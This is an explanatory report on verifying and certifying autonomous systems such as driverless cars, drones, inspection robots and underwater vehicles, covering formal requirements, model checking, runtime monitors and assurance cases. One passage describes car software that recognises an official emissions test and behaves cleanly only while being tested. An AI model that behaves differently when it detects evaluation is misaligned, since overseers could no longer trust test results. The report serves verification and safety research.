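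Other demands conflict with each other. Suppose a hospital robot has to pick out the urgent cases from two groups of 100 patients, and there are 50 in the first group and 20 in the second. One definition of fairness requires the robot to select the same share of each group. If it selects 35 patients from each, it misses at least 15 urgent cases in the first group and wrongly selects at least 15 patients in the second. Selecting only the urgent cases would break the equal-share rule. Engineers can build either robot, but they can't decide on technical grounds which one is fair.

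Safety and usefulness can conflict too. In a crowded market square, a driverless car is safest if it waits until nobody is in the way, but that may take hours. A human driver edges forward, and people move aside. To let a driverless car do this, somebody has to specify how much pressure it may put on pedestrians. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that no written standard covers social norms of this kind.

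The paper is a roadmap and defers the formal wording of requirements until later. It calls an autonomous system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce positive outcomes and reduce harmful ones. This is a reasonable general description, but a tester could not use it to decide that a machine had failed.

### Turning "do not cut in" into a number

One of the paper's examples comes from the Highway Code, the official rules and advice for people using British roads. Under the code, drivers who have started to overtake should return to the left as soon as they can, but not cut in. Learners pick up what this means from instructors and practice. A driverless car needs a more explicit rule, and some of the meaning is lost in writing one.

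Suppose the car travels at 25 metres per second (about 56 miles per hour) and overtakes another at 22 metres per second. Once it has passed, the gap between them grows by 3 metres every second. The engineer has to choose the gap at which the car may move back in front of the slower one.

The Highway Code also advises drivers on faster roads to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. The engineer might therefore count it as cutting in if the overtaken driver is left with a gap of less than two seconds, or 44 metres at 22 metres per second. A simulator can easily test this by measuring the gap in a million overtakes and reporting every violation. But the gap takes nearly 15 seconds to open, while the overtaking car travels about 370 metres. On a two-way road, the car would be on the wrong side for all of that distance, which few people would call moving back as soon as possible.

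The engineer could instead ask what gap prevents a collision. In the worst case, the overtaking car moves in and immediately brakes as hard as it can. If both cars brake equally well, the driver behind can stop in time when the gap g satisfies

g ≥ v₂r + v₂²/2b − v₁²/2b

Here v₁ is the speed of the overtaking car, v₂ the speed of the other car, r the second driver's reaction time and b the braking power of both cars. With a reaction time of one second and a b of 7 metres per second squared, the gap has to be 12 metres. The overtaking car can move back after four seconds, having travelled 100 metres, which is much closer to what people do.

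However, the formula strangely requires a smaller gap on a wet road. If the braking power of both cars falls by half, the required gap shrinks to less than 2 metres. The arithmetic is correct, because the overtaking car is going faster, so its stopping distance increases more and it ends up further ahead. But a driver who saw a car pull in 2 metres in front of them in the rain would still say that it had cut in, and would probably brake. The Highway Code advises doubling the two-second gap on wet roads, which gives 88 metres.

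Both requirements are precise and testable, and on a wet road they differ by a factor of more than 40. Neither captures the whole rule, because cutting in depends partly on what the other driver experiences. The engineer could add a minimum distance to the second version, then an exception for when a lorry is coming the other way and a tight gap is better than a head-on crash. That exception would need its own definition, and so on.

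The other driver may also speed up. If they reach 25 metres per second, the gap stops growing, and a car that strictly follows the 44-metre rule may never move back. Engineers can assume that drivers don't speed up while being overtaken, but some do. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that the safety of the whole system is in question whenever such an assumption fails.

Psychologists could show drivers recorded overtakes and ask which ones count as cutting in. The engineer would then have a requirement based on human judgement, though drivers would disagree about borderline cases and someone would still have to choose a threshold. This kind of collaboration is a good argument for the programme's mix of disciplines.

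### What the nodes reported

The verifiability node hoped to verify whom a machine benefits as well as what it does. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) distinguish reliability from "beneficiality", meaning that a system's decisions are for the user's benefit. They remark that people would be better off if a robot that intends harm were unreliable.

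One of their examples is a car that secretly pollutes more than the law allows. Its software might recognise an official emissions test and run the engine cleanly only while the test lasts. An examiner who checks one test run against the legal limit will find nothing wrong. Comparing several runs is more effective, because if a slightly different drive produces far higher emissions, the software is probably treating the official test as a special case. The node developed an algorithm that searches for such anomalies while a system runs. The method makes part of a vague demand for honesty testable, but it would miss a car that pollutes equally on every drive.

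The node's larger promise was a "verified autonomy store", from which developers could take components together with the evidence for them. The store would check each component on submission and after every update. Mousavi and colleagues planned to combine proofs, simulation, testing and monitoring, because no single method covers everything from a robot's motors to its conversations with users. They tried their methods on a firefighting drone and on a robot arm that helps people to dress. By the time of the article, they had designed the first languages for stating properties and had formally verified some rules for how an autonomous vehicle should behave at road junctions. These are useful steps, but the article gives no error rates or costs from which to judge how far away the store was.

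The *Final Report* (2024) from TAS-S, the security node, includes a method for inferring an uncooperative drone's intent from the way it moves. The node measured a 48.28% improvement in performance over traditional methods. This is hard to interpret without the starting point, and an airport deciding whether to act on the software's output would also need to know what the percentage measures. If older methods were right 60% of the time, a 48.28% increase in correct answers would raise accuracy to 89%, but a 48.28% reduction in errors would raise it only to 79%.

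The same node studied why people trust autonomous systems, using a panel survey and focus groups. Trust in regulators, trust in manufacturers and previous experience all correlated significantly with trust in the systems. This fits the idea that people judge a machine partly by the institutions around it. But a survey can't show that better regulation would raise trust, because some people may be more trusting in general. To find out, researchers would have to vary one factor, for example by telling only half the participants that an independent body had inspected the machine.

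Members of the public also told the researchers that they feared hacking, malfunctions, a lack of testing, unpredictable situations such as extreme weather, and job losses. Better engineering and better evidence could ease most of these worries, but might make the worry about jobs worse, because a more reliable driverless lorry gives its owner more reason to dismiss the driver.

Some of the node's strongest evidence concerns electronic stability control, a much simpler technology that brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Estimates of how much it reduces crashes range from 38% to 77%, depending on the method of analysis. Crashes were already falling before manufacturers introduced it, which makes its effect harder to isolate. Since estimates vary this much for an established safety feature with one narrow job, the effect of a machine that takes over all the driving will probably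 be even harder to measure.

### Promise and output

UKRI set the programme three objectives: to build a research community, carry out leading research with practical benefits, and give outsiders a single point of contact. None of these required the programme to show that any particular machine was trustworthy.

The security node did well by these objectives. By October 2024, its 34 members had produced 62 publications, which other researchers had cited 219 times. They had also contributed to ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics for autonomous vehicles, and started Mindgard, a company that sells security for AI systems. The standard is probably the most direct of these contributions to trustworthiness, because manufacturers can apply it to machines that the node never studied. Citations show that academics found the work useful, but that is only loosely connected to whether a robot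 is safe.

The programme presented its results in London in March 2024. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists 26 exhibits, including a system that helps hospital emergency departments assess patients, a robot that explains cause and effect to autistic children, and a jazz quartet with three AI players. Many of the exhibits, such as a decision-support tool for cancer care, were designed to help people rather than to work unsupervised. The verifiability node exhibited a framework "to quickly and easily verify complex autonomous systems". Mousavi and colleagues had described their long-term goal in almost the same words.

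Ramchurn said the showcase presented "early results" and invited visitors to point out gaps. That was a fair description of three years' work on such hard problems. But these accounts all come from people who ran the programme or worked on it. An independent evaluator could test the hub's stated aim more directly by taking a few of the machines, comparing the evidence their developers had before and after the programme, and checking whether users' trust had become more accurate.

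Before the programme's final results came out, UKRI awarded £31 million to a consortium called Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) in 2023, according to The Herald. Southampton also led this consortium, and RAi UK's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) names Ramchurn as chief executive. The consortium covers AI in general, and its name uses "responsible" where the old programme's used "trustworthy". Some philosophers would welcome the change, because responsibility clearly belongs to people.

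### Objections to "trustworthy" machines

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) that trust is a relationship between peers, and that software is not a peer. The philosopher Mark Ryan made a similar argument in *In AI We Trust* (2020). A friend who breaks a promise has let someone down and can be blamed for it. On Ryan's view, people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because it has no feelings towards them and cannot bear responsibility. Both writers worry that calling a machine trustworthy draws attention away from the people who built it and profit from it.

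Engineers can reply that they use "trustworthy" in a different sense. Lee and See's definition of trust requires an expectation of help under uncertainty, which a person can have of a machine. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would not change any test of a braking system. Engineers can also reply that an autonomous system includes people as well as machinery. Abeywickrama and colleagues define it this way, and say that the public holds the design team and its organisation responsible when something fails. The security node's survey results are consistent with that.

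Anyone who gives the second reply concedes much of what Bryson wants. If the trustworthiness of a driverless bus depends partly on its operator, then the evidence has to cover the operator's maintenance, record-keeping and willingness to withdraw a faulty vehicle. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the vast majority of system failures to such human and organisational mistakes, but give no figures. The objection also applies to beneficiality. Mousavi and colleagues ask what a machine "intends", but engineers can check only the goals somebody wrote into it, and a neural network may have no written goals to inspect.

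Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the European expert group, made a more political objection. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense and complained that industry had far too much influence on the group. He had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens, but the published guidelines contained no such prohibitions. He feared that companies could use a long debate about ethics to postpone binding law. He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

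The EU later passed a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. It bans some forms of social scoring, which partly addresses the fear of endless delay, but it does not apply to military systems. For engineers, Metzinger's objection applies whenever someone can call a system trustworthy without risking failure. A company that fills in its own checklist takes little risk, whereas the developers of SMIRK, the pedestrian-detection system, took more by setting numerical limits in advance, and they reported that their network, on its own, had exceeded one of them.

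The philosopher Onora O'Neill's objection applies to the programme's second aim. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she argues that trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it, and that polls of general attitudes give no guidance on whether they do. The node's survey of trust in autonomous systems has this weakness, since it can show who trusts such systems but not whether the systems deserve that trust.

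The hub could answer that its motto puts "trustworthy" before "trusted", and Abeywickrama and colleagues do want robots to *calibrate* people's trust. But a programme that takes calibration seriously has to count some refusals to use a system as successes. Suppose a public campaign raises the share of people willing to ride in driverless buses from 40% to 60%, by the same amount for a safe model and a dangerous one. The campaign has increased adoption without making people better at telling the two apart. A better experiment would show passengers evidence about both models and measure whether trust in the dangerous one falls.

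O'Neill's objection affects engineering work more than the other two objections do, because it changes what developers have to measure and publish. A passenger can decide whether to board a bus by reading a list of its known failures or a plain statement of the weather in which it should not run. Pedestrians and other drivers do not get that choice. The driver in the overtaking example never agreed to rely on the car that pulled in ahead and had no chance to read its safety case, so someone with the power to keep that car off the road has to examine the evidence for them.

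## A framework for certifying robots that make their own decisions

An inspector checks that a car's brakes and lights work, and an examiner tests whether the driver understands the rules and applies them sensibly. A driverless car makes the driver's decisions itself, so whoever approves it has to assess those decisions as well as its brakes and lights.

In 2020, Fisher and colleagues proposed a framework for certifying robots that make their own decisions. It sorts a machine's decisions into three layers, each needing its own rules and evidence. They also favour software that lets an examiner read its reasons for acting. Researchers have tried parts of this approach, in some cases before 2020, on a robot arm for removing space debris, a domestic robot and a design for inspecting nuclear plants.

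### What a licence takes for granted

Most standards for machines don't mention autonomy, and they rely on a competent person to interpret them. For instance, regulators expect a trained pilot to behave professionally, but no system requirement specifies what that involves. When software replaces the pilot, somebody has to write those requirements.

A human pilot will notice if a wing comes off the aircraft, so no rule tells pilots to keep checking that both wings are attached. Software receives only the signals its designers provide, and there may be no sensor for a missing wing. Fisher and colleagues mention a real flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

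One proposal is to start from the licence that a person needs for the same job. For each skill the licence tests, the regulator looks for an equivalent test of the software. A simulator can test physical skills, such as the fine adjustments needed for a landing. Knowledge is harder to test. A written exam works for people because they can't memorise every answer and have to reason about the subject, but a program could store all the answers without being able to use any of them. Testers therefore have to put the program in situations where it needs the knowledge, or prove that the program always acts on that knowledge.

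The regulator then lists what examiners never test because nearly everyone has it, such as common sense and a wish to stay alive. This second list is the difficult one to write, because people rarely notice what they take for granted. Engineers will probably find many of the omissions one at a time, as they did with the warehouse robot whose specification allowed walls to move. Some human tests can be dropped, such as whether a pilot accepts criticism, because they don't apply to an autopilot. Fisher and colleagues describe their process as an outline that needs more work.

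Regulators also have to state how much useful work they expect. A program that controls air traffic could prevent every collision by keeping all aircraft on the ground. To rule this out, the specification needs a minimum level of traffic or a maximum wait for take-off.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues take their examples of the three layers from flying.

| Layer | What it decides | Equivalent in a piloted aircraft | Existing regulation | Suitable verification methods |
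|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Immediate responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Technical standards for equipment and software | Simulation, testing, proofs about motion, monitoring |
| Rules | What to do in normal situations | Rules of the air | Written rules, addressed to people | Model checking, computer-checked proofs, automated code analysis, monitoring, testing |
| Principles | What to do when no rule fits or a rule should give way | Airmanship | Very little | Model checking of the decision program, monitors that block unacceptable actions |

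The reactions layer deals with quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance, so it suits proofs like the one behind the stopping-distance formula. The rules layer mostly makes separate choices, such as whether to give way or carry on. Model checking, an exhaustive search through everything a program can do, works well for such choices. Fewer methods are ready for the principles layer, and Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it.

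Unmanned aircraft are one of the seven domains the framework is applied to. A drone's reactions layer keeps it level in a gust of wind. Before an autopilot could replace this part of a pilot's work, engineers would have to show that it flies competently in a wide range of realistic conditions. Aviation standards already accept mathematical proof as part of the evidence for conventional flight software.

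The drone's rules layer determines, for example, which aircraft has to give way. Human pilots take a test on the rules of the air, and researchers have formally verified a drone's decision-making program against some of those rules. This partial coverage is a limitation, because a pilot who knew only half the rules would not get a licence.

The principles layer takes over when, for example, the drone is about to crash. Suppose the drone must not cross a virtual boundary around an empty field, but its only alternative is to come down in a populated area. Fisher and colleagues say it should warn air traffic control, cross the boundary and crash in the field. A drone with only a rules layer might obey the boundary and hit somebody. The 2016 US rules for small commercial drones avoided this problem by certifying a remote human operator, who supplies the judgement, and by keeping the drone within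 sight.

Software needs a ranking of outcomes to make such a choice. If the drone has to hit either a parked car or the pile of rubbish next to it, it should choose the rubbish. The designers might also adopt the seemingly reasonable rule that any injury to a person is worse than any damage to property. Applied strictly, this rule requires the drone to destroy the car even if its software calculates a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is behind the rubbish and no chance that anyone is in the car. Engineers can verify that a program follows its ranking, but someone else has to decide whether the ranking is right.

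Not every machine needs all three layers. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off when anything unusual happens, and the worst likely result is that somebody trips over it. A drone in mid-air, however, has no equally safe default. Automated trading programs could use a principles layer to suspend their normal strategy during a market crash, but Fisher and colleagues doubt that such a layer would be practical at the speed of trading. They also rate the potential harm from these programs as high, so a regulator cannot assume that dangerous systems will have a principles layer to inspect.

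### Beliefs, goals and plans

To check decisions in the upper two layers, an examiner must be able to read them. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a kind of program that makes this easier. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a workshop that Marie Farrell and three colleagues organised, describes the design as mature and widely adopted.

A belief is a statement that the program currently stores as true, such as "the door is open". A desire is a goal, and an intention is a goal that the program has committed to pursuing. The program pursues its intentions through plans, which specify what to do when certain events occur and certain beliefs hold. It repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, selects a goal, finds a plan whose conditions match its beliefs, and carries out the next step. None of this requires a mind, and an engineer could describe even a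 thermostat in these terms, though a thermostat is simple enough to understand without them.

After an accident, an investigator can look up the beliefs, goal and plan that the program was acting on. For the speeding car, these records would show whether it broke the limit on purpose. Countries can differ on whether deliberate speeding is ever legal. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even to save a life, because speeding endangers others. A manufacturer selling the same car in several countries would need to know whether its software ever speeds on purpose.

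A neural network that converts camera images directly into steering commands keeps no comparable record. An investigator can replay the images and reproduce the steering, but has to infer the reason for it. A BDI agent has explicit goals, so an examiner can read them and check for what Mousavi and colleagues call beneficiality. The examiner needs access to the program to do this, and the manufacturer may regard it as a trade secret.

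### Model checking a small robot

A model checker takes a description of the system and a requirement written in logic, then searches every possible run. It either confirms that the requirement always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the requirement.

Suppose a robot waits in a corridor outside a room that contains radioactive material. It has three beliefs, each of which can be yes or no: radiation in the room is high, an inspection is due, and the battery is low. It also has four plans and always uses the first one that applies:

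1. If the battery is low, drive to the charger by the shortest route.
2. If radiation is high, wait in the corridor.
3. If an inspection is due, enter the room and take photographs.
4. Otherwise, wait in the corridor.

The shortest route to the charger goes through the room. The requirement is that the robot must never enter when it believes radiation is high, or in logic:

□(B high → ¬enter)

The square means "at every step of every run", B means "the robot believes", the arrow means "if so, then", and ¬ means "not". Three yes/no beliefs give 2³ = 8 states.

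| State | Radiation high? | Inspection due? | Battery low? | Action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Wait | Met |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Cross the room to the charger | Met |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Enter and take photographs | Met |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Cross the room to the charger | Met |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Wait | Met |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Cross the room to the charger | Violated |
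| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Wait | Met |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cross the room to the charger | Violated |

A model checker might report a counterexample in which the robot starts in state 1, then enters state 7 when an inspection falls due and radiation rises. It correctly waits there until its battery runs down, which puts it in state 8, and then it drives into the room. Testers who charged the robot before every trial would see only states 1, 3, 5 and 7 and could easily miss the fault.

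The obvious repair, putting the radiation plan first, makes the robot meet the requirement in all eight states. But if radiation stays high, the robot waits in the corridor until its battery is flat. A robot that never moved would also meet the requirement, so the engineers need a second one, that a robot with a low battery eventually reaches the charger. A model checker would show that the repaired program does not meet the second requirement. If a longer route avoids the room, the robot can meet both requirements by taking it.

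A person can check eight states without special software, but state-space explosion applies here too, and 30 beliefs give about a billion states. Model checkers can often handle large numbers of states by treating many of them as a group, although Fisher and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a model too large for current tools. The model may also differ from the finished program. Program model checking avoids this problem by searching the actual code, but it can be slow. The Autonomy and Verification Network, a group of UK researchers, has worked on extending program model checking to BDI agents, especially for checking legal and ethical requirements.

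### When the beliefs are wrong

The proof covers what the robot does given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. Suppose radiation is high on 50 inspection days a year, and the detector misses it 1% of the time. The robot will then enter a dangerous room about once every two years. The theorem will still be correct, because the robot believed each time that radiation was low.

A robot with no detector could enter at any time without violating the requirement, because it would never believe that radiation is high. A better requirement would allow the robot to enter only if it has a recent reading that shows low radiation. That would deal with a missing detector, but not with one that gives a false reading. For that, engineers need other evidence, such as calibration tests and records of past failures.

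Even so, dividing the problem this way helps engineers find and repair faults. If the robot enters a dangerous room, its records show whether it believed that radiation was high. If it did, the decision program is faulty. Otherwise, investigators should check the detector and the software that interprets its signal. The engineers can then repair the faulty part and may be able to keep much of their evidence about the other part.

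### Proof, monitors and a robot arm for space debris

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) combines several kinds of evidence about one machine. The machine has no BDI agent, so the study tests the idea of using different methods for different parts, but not the idea of making a robot's reasons readable.

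The machine is a spacecraft designed to remove spent rocket stages from orbit using a camera, an arm and a gripper. Its software uses the camera's data to find the best place to grip the stage's motor nozzle. The arm then grips the nozzle and pulls the stage closer. The stage cannot assist in its capture, and people cannot easily reach the spacecraft if something goes wrong.

The team began with two requirements: the spacecraft must grasp the target at the best point and pull it closer, and it must not collide with the target. They broke these down into more detailed requirements, for a total of 20. For example, the camera must stay at least 0.5 metres from the target, the gripper must apply a force of 180 newtons, and the arm must pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres.

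They wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English using FRET, a NASA tool that translates it into logic. Some meaning was lost in the process. The ordinary English version of one requirement is that the software shall generate "several" possible grasping points, but the formal version requires only zero or more, which an empty list satisfies. Another requirement, listed under the ban on collisions, is that the spacecraft and the target must never have the same position, but two large objects collide well before their centres meet. Other requirements limit where the spacecraft may touch the target, but proving this one would show little about safety.

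The team used a program verifier called Dafny to check how the software chooses a grasping point. The programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs, and Dafny tries to prove that if the first condition holds, the second will too. The main claims were that the software returns the best grasping point if there is one, and an error message if there isn't. The original software was in Python, so the team translated the algorithm into Dafny's language. The proof applies only to the translation, so somebody still has to make sure that the Python program does the same thing.

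A proof about choosing a grasping point does not show that the arm will reach it, so the team also built runtime monitors for some of the requirements. They tested the monitors by fault injection, deliberately introducing errors to see whether the monitors would detect them. They ran experiments in simulation and on a physical test rig.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that the monitors detected injected faults. The experiments also showed that some requirements which seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. This could happen with the gripper, because a simulator can treat 180 newtons as a number in the program, while a real gripper has friction, wear and a motor that may not deliver exactly the force set in the software. Farrell led the study and helped organise the workshop behind the later report, so this is not an independent assessment,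 but researchers have little reason to exaggerate a gap in their own evidence.

Detecting injected faults shows that monitors can catch errors their makers thought of, but it is weaker evidence that they can catch unexpected ones. Detection may also come too late, as when a monitor reports a collision that has already happened. Fisher and colleagues therefore consider this method unsuitable for safety requirements that a system must never break. For these, engineers need a proof, or a monitor that acts on an earlier warning sign such as the distance to the target.

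*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) notes that verification began when development was almost complete. The team had to reorganise some of the Python code, but the work was easier because the software was already fairly modular. Starting this late could take much more work if the software were more tangled.

### A domestic robot that users can reprogram

Care-O-bot is a mobile robot assistant. Researchers studied it in a house at the University of Hertfordshire, where sensors monitor the rooms and the people in them. The robot uses high-level rules to decide when to move, speak or change its lights. The researchers used model checking to verify properties of these decisions.

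The occupants can also create new behaviours by combining the robot's existing actions, so the robot's rules may change after an examiner has checked them. Suppose one rule keeps the robot with an occupant until she has taken her medicine, and she adds another that sends it to the front door whenever the bell rings. Each rule is sensible alone, but if the new one has priority, the robot may leave before she has taken the medicine and never return to remind her. The researchers gave users some help verifying the behaviours they added, which could reveal such conflicts before the robot acts on them.

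Fisher and colleagues describe a choice that arises with any robot of this kind. The robot can stop working while software checks its new behaviour, or keep working while a faster check runs. Another question is what the robot should do when its owner asks for something that breaks a regulation. They point out that refusing over a minor illegality quickly erodes the owner's trust, while obeying can build it. The owner may therefore trust the robot more as it becomes less trustworthy.

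It is unclear who would approve a robot that makes its own decisions. Some authorities treat domestic robots as industrial robots, others as medical devices or ordinary electrical machines. A standard for one category may miss hazards that matter in another. For instance, an electrical standard would not normally cover a robot's failure to raise the alarm when its owner collapses.

Model checking the rules also doesn't show how people respond to the robot, so the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project combined formal verification with simulation and evaluation by users. In a related study of a robot that hands a table leg to a person, researchers used formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments, and corrected the models or requirements of one method with results from another. The robot was supposed to release the leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure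 were right. Researchers can assume in a model that the robot senses these correctly, but an experiment with a real person may show that it doesn't.

### An independent safety agent for nuclear inspection

Operators of nuclear plants need regular photographs of areas that contain radioactive material, and sending a robot to take them reduces people's exposure to radiation. The industry makes limited use of AI because developers have trouble demonstrating that it is safe for specific tasks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a design for a small wheeled robot with a safety system separate from its control system.

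The safety system is a BDI agent that runs in parallel with the control system and supervises it. In such designs, the agent can intercept an unsafe action, substitute a safer one and explain why. This resembles the runtime assurance that the Pentagon's researchers proposed, except that the monitor can reason about goals and exceptions as well as fixed limits. A more capable monitor is harder to verify, so the engineers should let it decide only what the job requires.

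The design requires the two systems to be physically separate and independent. If the corridor robot's control system and safety system each have a detector that misses high radiation 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. With 50 dangerous days a year, the robot would wrongly enter the room about once every 200 years instead of once every two years. If both systems rely on the same detector, the safety system can't prevent these errors. Two detectors of the same model may also fail together, for example if heat affects both.

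This protection makes needless stops more common. If either system can stop the robot, and each raises a false alarm 1% of the time, the robot stops needlessly about 2% of the time. That is harmless in a corridor, but if the robot stops deep inside a radioactive area, somebody may have to go in and fetch it.

The planned evidence includes program model checking, runtime verification and simulation. A regulator can see from the design where to look for each kind of evidence, but not how much is enough. According to the workshop report, demonstrating acceptable assurance for autonomy in a nuclear plant remains an open problem.

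### Do readable decision-makers scale?

Critics can object that this works because the decisions are simple. Somebody has to write the beliefs, goals and plans by hand, and a busy street contains far more situations than a corridor. A neural network can learn from millions of examples without anyone listing the situations. The workshop report accepts that learned programs usually scale better, though symbolic ones such as BDI agents are often easier to understand and verify.

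The researchers propose combining the two. A neural network might recognise objects and control movement, while a BDI agent decides what to do about those objects. Engineers could then verify each part by a method that suits it. Methods for neural networks are in development, some of them in DARPA's programme on systems that learn. Alternatively, a learned controller could run the machine under the supervision of a symbolic safety agent, as in the nuclear design. The agent would then need rules only for unacceptable actions, which may be far fewer than the rules for everything the machine does.

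This is a good answer for machines whose important choices people can state in words. It is less convincing for perception, because the symbolic part depends on beliefs that the learned part supplies. In the workshop report's example, a car detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and concludes that a pedestrian is crossing the road. A BDI agent would brake, and its records would give a clear and sensible reason for the mistake.

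Evidence that the combination works in practice is also limited, because the methods have mostly been tried on systems where the objection applies least. Machine learning is "not central" in eight of the 11 case studies in the workshop report, including the debris arm and Care-O-bot.

How much an examiner can learn from checking the agent depends on how engineers divide the work between the agent and the learned part. If the learned part reports only that radiation is high or that the floor is wet, the agent still has to decide what to do, and an examiner can check that decision. If the learned part instead reports that the room is safe to enter, it has already made the decision, and the agent's plan is a single line, "if the room is safe, enter". A model checker could verify that plan almost instantly, but the examiner would learn nothing about how the robot judges safety.

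## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and an underwater vehicle that learns

A decision program that gets its information from a neural network is only as reliable as the network. In 2017, DARPA began looking for ways to produce evidence about learned components like these, both before a machine enters service and while it operates. One of the machines its researchers worked on is a small underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipe along the seabed, where nobody can easily take over if it makes a mistake.

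### Why training breaks the chain of evidence

Engineers usually justify safety-critical software by tracing each requirement to a design, the design to particular lines of code, and the code to tests. If a vehicle must surface when its battery is low, a reviewer can find the line that compares the battery level with a threshold and check what happens next.

A learning-enabled component is a part whose behaviour comes from training data. The underwater vehicle uses one, a neural network, to detect damage to its thrusters, the motor-driven propellers that move it. The network has 13 inputs, 22 possible answers and three layers of units in between, which gives it 12,710 adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers from examples, and no single number corresponds to a requirement such as "report a damaged front-left thruster". The examples largely serve as the specification, but they don't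 define what the network should do in situations they omit.

Another problem described in DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* is that current assurance methods assume a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA's answer is "continual assurance", in which developers provide provisional evidence at design time, then monitor and update it during operation. The underwater vehicle's thruster network is trained beforehand and does not learn at sea, but the assessment of how far to rely on it changes during a mission.

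### The programme

DARPA held a meeting for prospective researchers in 2017 (Route Fifty, *Self-improvement for autonomous systems*, 2017). The programme's first phase lasted 18 months and had ended by January 2020. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still described the programme in the present tense in May 2022 (*Assured Autonomy*, 2022). DARPA's programme page gives no budget, but the research institute SRI lists its own share as $2.02 million in *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*.

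The programme was to produce publicly available tools for designing and checking systems with learned parts. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations from the first phase.

| Vehicle | Evaluation team | Research teams | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on the ground | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT Inc. | Follow the centreline while taxiing and avoid obstacles |
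| Off-road military vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Underwater vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map |

The aircraft's safety software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. The underwater vehicle completed its inspection with only basic instructions. DARPA reports, without giving figures, that learning significantly reduced the time and energy the vehicle needed, which is evidence of usefulness rather than safety. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said the technologies needed important further work before deployment, including coverage of more hazards and better resistance to changes in the environment.

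### A vehicle out of reach

Karsai explains in *Autonomy and Safe Artificial Intelligence* why underwater vehicles need so much autonomy. Communication through water is poor, so remote control requires a cable. The few available navigation sensors give noisy data, and the vehicle may meet sideways currents, fishing nets and other obstacles.

Karsai's group at Vanderbilt used the BlueROV2, a low-cost vehicle that a person normally steers through a cable. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated version that steers itself. Side-scan sonar produces an image of the seabed on both sides of the vehicle, and a neural network picks out the pipe in it. Another network processes the signal from a forward-looking sonar, which is used to detect obstacles. A planner then chooses a heading, speed and depth, and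 a controller converts these into commands for six thrusters, four for horizontal movement and two for vertical.

An "autonomy manager" supervises all this with a behaviour tree, a ranked set of checks and actions that the software runs through at regular intervals, typically once a second. A low battery has the highest priority and sends the vehicle to the surface. At a lower priority, the vehicle heads home if it has strayed too far. If it loses the pipe for two minutes, it circles until it finds the pipe again. It waits that long because some stretches of pipe are buried.

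Engineers can trace these rules with the usual methods. For the learned parts, the researchers used a hazard diagram, an assurance case, mathematical verification and monitors that run during the mission.

### From an obstacle to a collision

A bow-tie diagram shows how an everyday event can turn into an accident. It has threats on the left, the dangerous situation they can lead to in the middle, and the consequences on the right, with barriers between them that can interrupt the sequence. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) includes one for the BlueROV2. The threat is an obstacle that appears less than 30 metres away, the dangerous situation is an obstacle within 5 metres, and the consequence is a collision.

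If the barriers fail independently, the collision rate is

collisions per hour = threats per hour × P(first barrier fails) × P(second barrier fails)

Hartsell and colleagues' software repeatedly estimates the vehicle's collision rate during a mission, using failure rates that depend on the current conditions. Suppose the vehicle meets two obstacles an hour, its obstacle avoidance fails 5% of the time, and its emergency stop fails 10% of the time. It will collide once every 100 hours on average. If a damaged thruster raises the failure rates to 20% and 50%, it will collide once every five hours.

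The team estimated the rates from 350 simulations with different obstacle sizes, obstacle distances and thruster faults. In one simulated mission, a thruster's efficiency fell to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 once the vehicle adjusted its other thrusters. The team was still checking these estimates against larger numbers of runs.

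They tested the method more thoroughly on a simulated car. Over 608 simulated scenes, risk estimates that changed with the conditions matched the collisions better than a single average rate did, although they were too high in the most dangerous scenes. This is good evidence that the method can tell bad conditions from good ones. Because the car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, the test is weak evidence that the method can estimate the risk of a rare accident. The team's formula for estimating failure rates would give about 1 in 350 even if a barrier never failed in 350 trials, so estimating much lower rates would need many more simulations.

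Like the nuclear robot's two detectors, the barriers may share a weakness. If obstacle avoidance fails only when the sonar misses an obstacle, and the emergency stop uses the same sonar, both fail together and the undamaged vehicle has 0.1 collisions an hour instead of 0.01.

### An assurance case that changes during the mission

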